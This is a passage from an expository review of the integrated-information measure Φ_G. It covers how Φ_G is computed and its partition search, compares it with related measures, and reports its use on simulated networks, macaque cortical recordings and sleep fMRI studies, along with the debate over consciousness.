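The two approaches can give very different results for the swap system. If its units start in the same state, they will always match, and each unit's own past predicts its present perfectly. The transfer entropies, stochastic interaction and Φ_G are then all zero, just as they would be if each unit kept its own state. But an experimenter who flipped only x₁ would see y₂ change. If the experimenter set the units to each of the four past states equally often, Φ_G would rise to 1 bit and stochastic interaction to 2 bits.

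Amari and colleagues consider Φ_G the measure closest to the original philosophy of IIT. But they concede that the "causal influences quantified in this paper do not necessarily mean actual causation".

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) compared Φ_T with the measures of IIT 3.0 and 4.0 in simulated agents that learned to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each agent predicted what its sensors would detect using an internal model of two, three or four binary elements, and its own actions served as the known outside influence. The experiment ran 1,000 agents with each model size for 50,000 steps, and the analysis started halfway through.

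The IIT measures correlated with one another, but more weakly with Φ_T. With four elements, agents whose models predicted better strongly tended to have a higher Φ_T, and this tendency was weaker for the IIT measures. Langer and colleagues find even a weak correlation surprising because the measures work so differently. Unlike Φ_T, the measures from IIT 3.0 and 4.0 depend on the system's current state and ignore outside influences, and they compare distributions differently. They also take so much computation that the experiment, which did not include Φ_G, could not go much beyond four elements.

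## What has Φ_G shown in simulations and brains?

Calculating Φ_G for a real system requires finding the closest disconnected model for each of many partitions, then choosing the partition that loses the least information. Each search needs only covariance matrices if the data are Gaussian, but must cover whole distributions if the data are discrete. For twenty on-off elements, the joint distribution of past and present has about a trillion entries.

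The studies described here therefore treat their data as Gaussian whenever they calculate Φ_G for more than two elements. A Gaussian model captures only linear dependence, so it can miss nonlinear interactions. For example, suppose one present bit is the XOR of two independent fair past bits, and the other present bit is random. Φ_G is 1 bit, but a Gaussian estimate would be zero because no past bit is correlated with any present bit.

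The studies also assume stationarity, meaning the system's statistics stay the same throughout the recording. Mediano and colleagues note that the statistics probably change over a long recording, but a short one may not include all the states the system would visit.

### Finding the weakest partition

Two unconnected halves do not form an integrated system, however strongly the elements within each half interact. IIT therefore requires measuring integration across the partition that loses the least information, called the minimum information partition. There are 4,213,597 ways to divide just 12 elements into groups. Most studies consider only divisions into two parts. For Φ_G, this is enough to find the minimum, because dividing a part further never reduces the loss. But the number of two-part divisions roughly doubles with each added element.

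Kitazono and colleagues shortened the search with Queyranne's algorithm, which finds the minimum of certain functions of a set without trying every set. The function has to be submodular, meaning that adding an element to a set raises the function at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. The mutual information between the histories of two parts is submodular, but stochastic interaction and Φ_G are not. The algorithm might therefore miss their minimum, and Kitazono and colleagues tested how often it did.

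With 14 elements, the researchers could check the algorithm against all 8,191 two-part divisions. It found the correct one for Φ_G in every randomly connected network and in 97% of networks made of two unconnected halves. When it missed, it chose the second- or third-best division, which split off a single element instead of separating the halves. The true Φ_G of such a network is zero, so these errors make a divided system look slightly integrated. In networks of 20 elements, the algorithm always agreed with a slower random search. The algorithm needed 2,679 evaluations of Φ_G, compared with 524,287 for an exhaustive search. The fitted timing curves imply that it takes about 90 seconds for 20 elements and about 55 hours for 100.

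The partition that loses the least information often separates one element from all the others, because a single element can share only a limited amount of information. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, consider such splits biologically uninformative. They look for the partition with the smallest Φ_G after dividing by the entropy of the lower-entropy part, which favours parts of similar size. They then report the unnormalised Φ_G across that partition.

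Kitazono and colleagues object that the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. This entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from volts to microvolts leaves Φ_G the same but adds about 20 bits of entropy for every electrode in a part, so a different partition may have the lowest normalized Φ_G. Researchers who divide by entropy therefore have to fix the scale of their signals first.

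Toker and Sommer's search uses spectral clustering, a method for dividing a network into groups of similar size with weak links between them. They build the network from the correlations between signals, cluster it at a range of thresholds, and keep the candidate partition with the lowest normalized Φ_G. The search found the best partition in 95 of 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 elements. Queyranne's algorithm, which was not designed for the normalized problem, found it in three.

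### Six measures on the same networks

In 2018, Mediano and colleagues compared Φ_G with five other measures on simulated networks with linear Gaussian dynamics. The others were "whole minus parts", stochastic interaction, the decoding measure Φ*, causal density and integrated synergy, which is the predictive information that the parts provide only in combination. They divided every network into equal halves so that differences in partitioning would not affect the comparison. There are 35 ways to halve a network of eight elements.

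Mediano and colleagues first took the two-unit system from the earlier worked example and increased the correlation between the noise in the two units. This does not change Φ_G, which is 0.297 bits at any noise correlation below 1, whereas each transfer entropy falls from 0.152 bits with independent noise to 0.022 bits at a correlation of 0.9. They count this against Φ_G because the units become copies of each other as the noise becomes identical, and they think a good measure should then approach zero. Only Φ*, causal density and integrated synergy did.

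Φ_G stays high because of the small remaining difference between the units. In the real system, this difference is new noise at every step and does not affect the next step. In the disconnected model, each unit depends on its own past, so some of the difference wrongly carries over. The KL divergence measures this error relative to the size of the difference, so the error counts just as much when the difference is tiny. In brain recordings, nearby signals can be highly correlated, so Φ_G may depend on small differences between them that measurement error can easily distort.

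Mediano and colleagues next compared six networks of eight elements, scaled to the same overall coupling strength and with independent noise. Φ_G was highest for a one-way ring and lowest for a network in which every element was connected to every other. The mutual information between the ring's past and present is about 9.6 bits, and cutting the ring into two halves severs two connections and loses 2.4 bits. In the fully connected network, the elements mostly repeat one another, so the mutual information is only about 1.3 bits, and Φ_G cannot exceed that. The six networks had the same order by Φ_G as by mutual information. Φ_G tended to be lower in networks that scored higher on a standard index of "small-world" structure, which combines tight local clusters with short paths between distant elements.

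In random networks, Φ_G rose markedly with the density of connections, while the other five measures were highest at intermediate densities. But when Mediano and colleagues plotted the measures against the average correlation between elements, Φ_G peaked in the middle range, as did Φ*, causal density and integrated synergy.

They concluded that Φ_G mostly reflects coupling strength, and recommended the other three for further development. They were looking for a measure of dynamical complexity, which is high when a system's parts are both distinct and connected. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari instead wanted to measure the influence between parts without counting shared noise, and a measure that follows coupling and is largely unaffected by noise correlation fits that aim.

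### Different kinds of integration in one number

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues offered an explanation for why the measures disagree in *Beyond integrated information* (2019), and developed it in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2025). They classify the information held by two elements as redundant if either element alone provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it takes both together. Information can be in any of four states in the past (redundant, unique to one element, unique to the other, or synergistic) and any of the same four in the present, which gives 16 combinations.

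For each combination, they constructed a system containing one bit of that kind and nothing else, and worked out whether each measure was positive, negative or zero. Their analysis covers Φ_G:

| What happens to the information | Φ_G | Causal density | Integrated synergy | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in one element | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in both elements | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
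| Stays in the combination only | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Spreads from one element to both | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from one element to the other | + | + | 0 | + |
| Goes from both elements to one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes from the combination to one or both elements | + | + | + | + |
| Goes from one or both elements to the combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |

Φ_G thus mixes copying, transfer and the effect of combined past states on individual elements. It leaves out information about the present that appears only when one looks at the elements together. Three of their example systems show this. In the first, a bit moves from one element to the other. In the second, one element becomes the XOR of both past states. In the third, each present state is random, but the two match exactly when the past states matched. "Whole minus parts" is 1 bit for all three. Φ_G is 1 bit for the first two but zero for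 the third, because neither present state on its own depends on the past.

This omission cannot arise in a linear Gaussian system, because any influence between parts of such a system changes the prediction for some individual element. So the simulations and brain studies that assume Gaussian data could not have revealed it.

Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of a system rather than approximating a single quantity. This conclusion is too strong for Φ_G and causal density, which have the same signs throughout the table. Their values differ because causal density can count the same information twice.

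The 2025 paper also analyzes 1,053 sets of time series from biological, physical, social and artificial systems, though not with Φ_G. Variables that stored more information also tended to send more, with an average correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to −0.001 after Mediano and colleagues removed information that stays in one element and also spreads to another, which counts as both storage and transfer. Φ_G includes such information too, so it could correlate with storage for the same reason.

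### Recordings from monkeys

Kitazono and colleagues tested their search on recordings from 64 pairs of electrodes on the brain surface of an awake macaque with its eyes covered. In 100 random selections of 14 signals from one minute of data, Queyranne's algorithm always found the correct partition for Φ_G. For all 64 signals, they calculated only stochastic interaction because Φ_G took too long to compute.

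Toker and Sommer tested spectral clustering on one minute of data from each of two awake, resting macaques, recorded with 125 electrodes on the left cortex. The signals were approximately Gaussian. In sets of 14 electrodes, which were small enough to check every partition, spectral clustering found the best partition in 46 of 112 sets from one animal and 67 of 112 from the other. The average error in normalized Φ_G was at most 0.0002 bits.

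Across the whole left cortex, the weakest partition separated sensory areas at the back from association areas at the front, largely in one animal and fully in the other, Chibi. The evidence for this boundary is weaker in Chibi, because a ten-day random search found two other partitions with slightly lower normalized Φ_G. These were about as similar to each other, and to the front-back division, as two random halvings of the cortex would be. Chibi's cortex seems to have several almost equally weak partitions, so a value of Φ_G may be meaningful even when the boundary used to calculate it is not.

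Toker and Sommer also simulated 950 networks of 100 coupled oscillators to see which structures integrate the most information. They started with regular networks, in which each oscillator was connected only to its neighbours, and replaced more and more of these links with random ones. Φ_G rose with global efficiency (a correlation of 0.91), a measure of how short the paths between elements are, and fell with modularity (−0.90), the degree to which a network divides into separate communities.

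Part of this result follows from how Φ_G is calculated. A regular ring of 100 elements with six neighbours each has 300 connections, and cutting 12 of them divides it in half. After random rewiring, dividing the network in half requires cutting more connections, so the weakest partition loses more information.

In the monkeys, Φ_G peaked when the past and present were about 100 milliseconds apart. Toker and Sommer note that this is roughly the timescale of conscious perception. But both animals were awake throughout, so the recordings cannot show whether Φ_G changes with consciousness.

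### Sleep

Onoda and Akama (2024), in *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, compared states of consciousness using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 33 healthy young volunteers. Many of them fell asleep in the scanner, while electrodes tracked their sleep stage. Onoda and Akama sorted the 15-minute scanning sessions into three groups by predominant stage: 79 sessions were mostly wakefulness, 64 were mostly the lightest sleep stage (N1), and 46 were mostly the next stage (N2).

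To limit the computation, the researchers calculated Φ_G for 35 of 100 brain regions. They chose these 35 because the regions formed a strongly interconnected core in scans of 957 other people, both during rest and during seven tasks. If IIT is right, the decline during sleep should appear in this core.

At the original sampling rate of one scan every 2.13 seconds, Φ_G did not differ significantly between the groups. Onoda and Akama then interpolated the data to three times that rate, to match the other dataset. After interpolation, Φ_G was 0.65 lower in the N2 group than in the wakeful group (95% interval 0.18 to 1.14). The mutual information between past and present did not change significantly, which fits IIT's emphasis on integration rather than the total amount of information.

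However, interpolation fills the gaps between scans with values calculated from neighbouring scans. This makes the signal smoother and easier to predict from its own past, and it shortens the interval over which Φ_G measures influence. Onoda and Akama call for scans recorded at a high rate to rule out an effect of interpolation. Φ_G also fell by a similar amount (0.70) outside the core, so the decline was not specific to the regions that were supposed to matter most.

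The calculation also assumes that each session is a single stationary Gaussian process, although many sessions included several sleep stages. In the N2 group, only 65% of the time was spent in N2, and another 27% was spent in N1. The difference between groups may therefore understate the difference between stages, or partly reflect the transitions between them.

Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, used a different measure, the Φ of IIT 4.0, whose values are not comparable with Φ_G. Onoda calculated it for groups of neurons in mice and rats, treating each circuit as a system of four on-off elements. In the visual cortex of 19 mice, Φ was lower in non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep than in wakefulness. When Onoda equalized firing rates in the systems based on cortical layers, the difference was no longer significant.

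### From integration to consciousness

In Alvarez's 2016 article, Oizumi took the view that integrating information is sufficient for consciousness. Seth objected in the same article that too many things would then count as conscious. Φ_G illustrates his objection, since it is positive for two linear equations that influence each other and for simulated oscillators. Measuring Φ_G cannot settle the disagreement, because Oizumi and Seth could agree on how much information a system integrates and still disagree about whether that is enough for consciousness.

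Φ_G could be used to test Oizumi's claim that a digital camera integrates nothing, but the recorded signals alone could mislead. When a bright object moves across the sensor, the past state of one photodiode helps to predict the next state of its neighbour, so Φ_G calculated from these signals would be above zero even though the photodiodes do not interact. A correct test would have to account for the incoming light or intervene on the photodiodes. The same problem affects recordings from a brain responding to a changing scene.

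Oizumi also suggested that a measure of integration might one day help to monitor patients under anaesthesia. Φ_G values could support this claim more directly than any other, because a monitor can work even if IIT is false. Φ_G would have to fall reliably when a patient loses consciousness and rise again on waking, in recordings short enough to be useful during surgery. Neither the monkey recordings nor the fMRI sleep study tested this.
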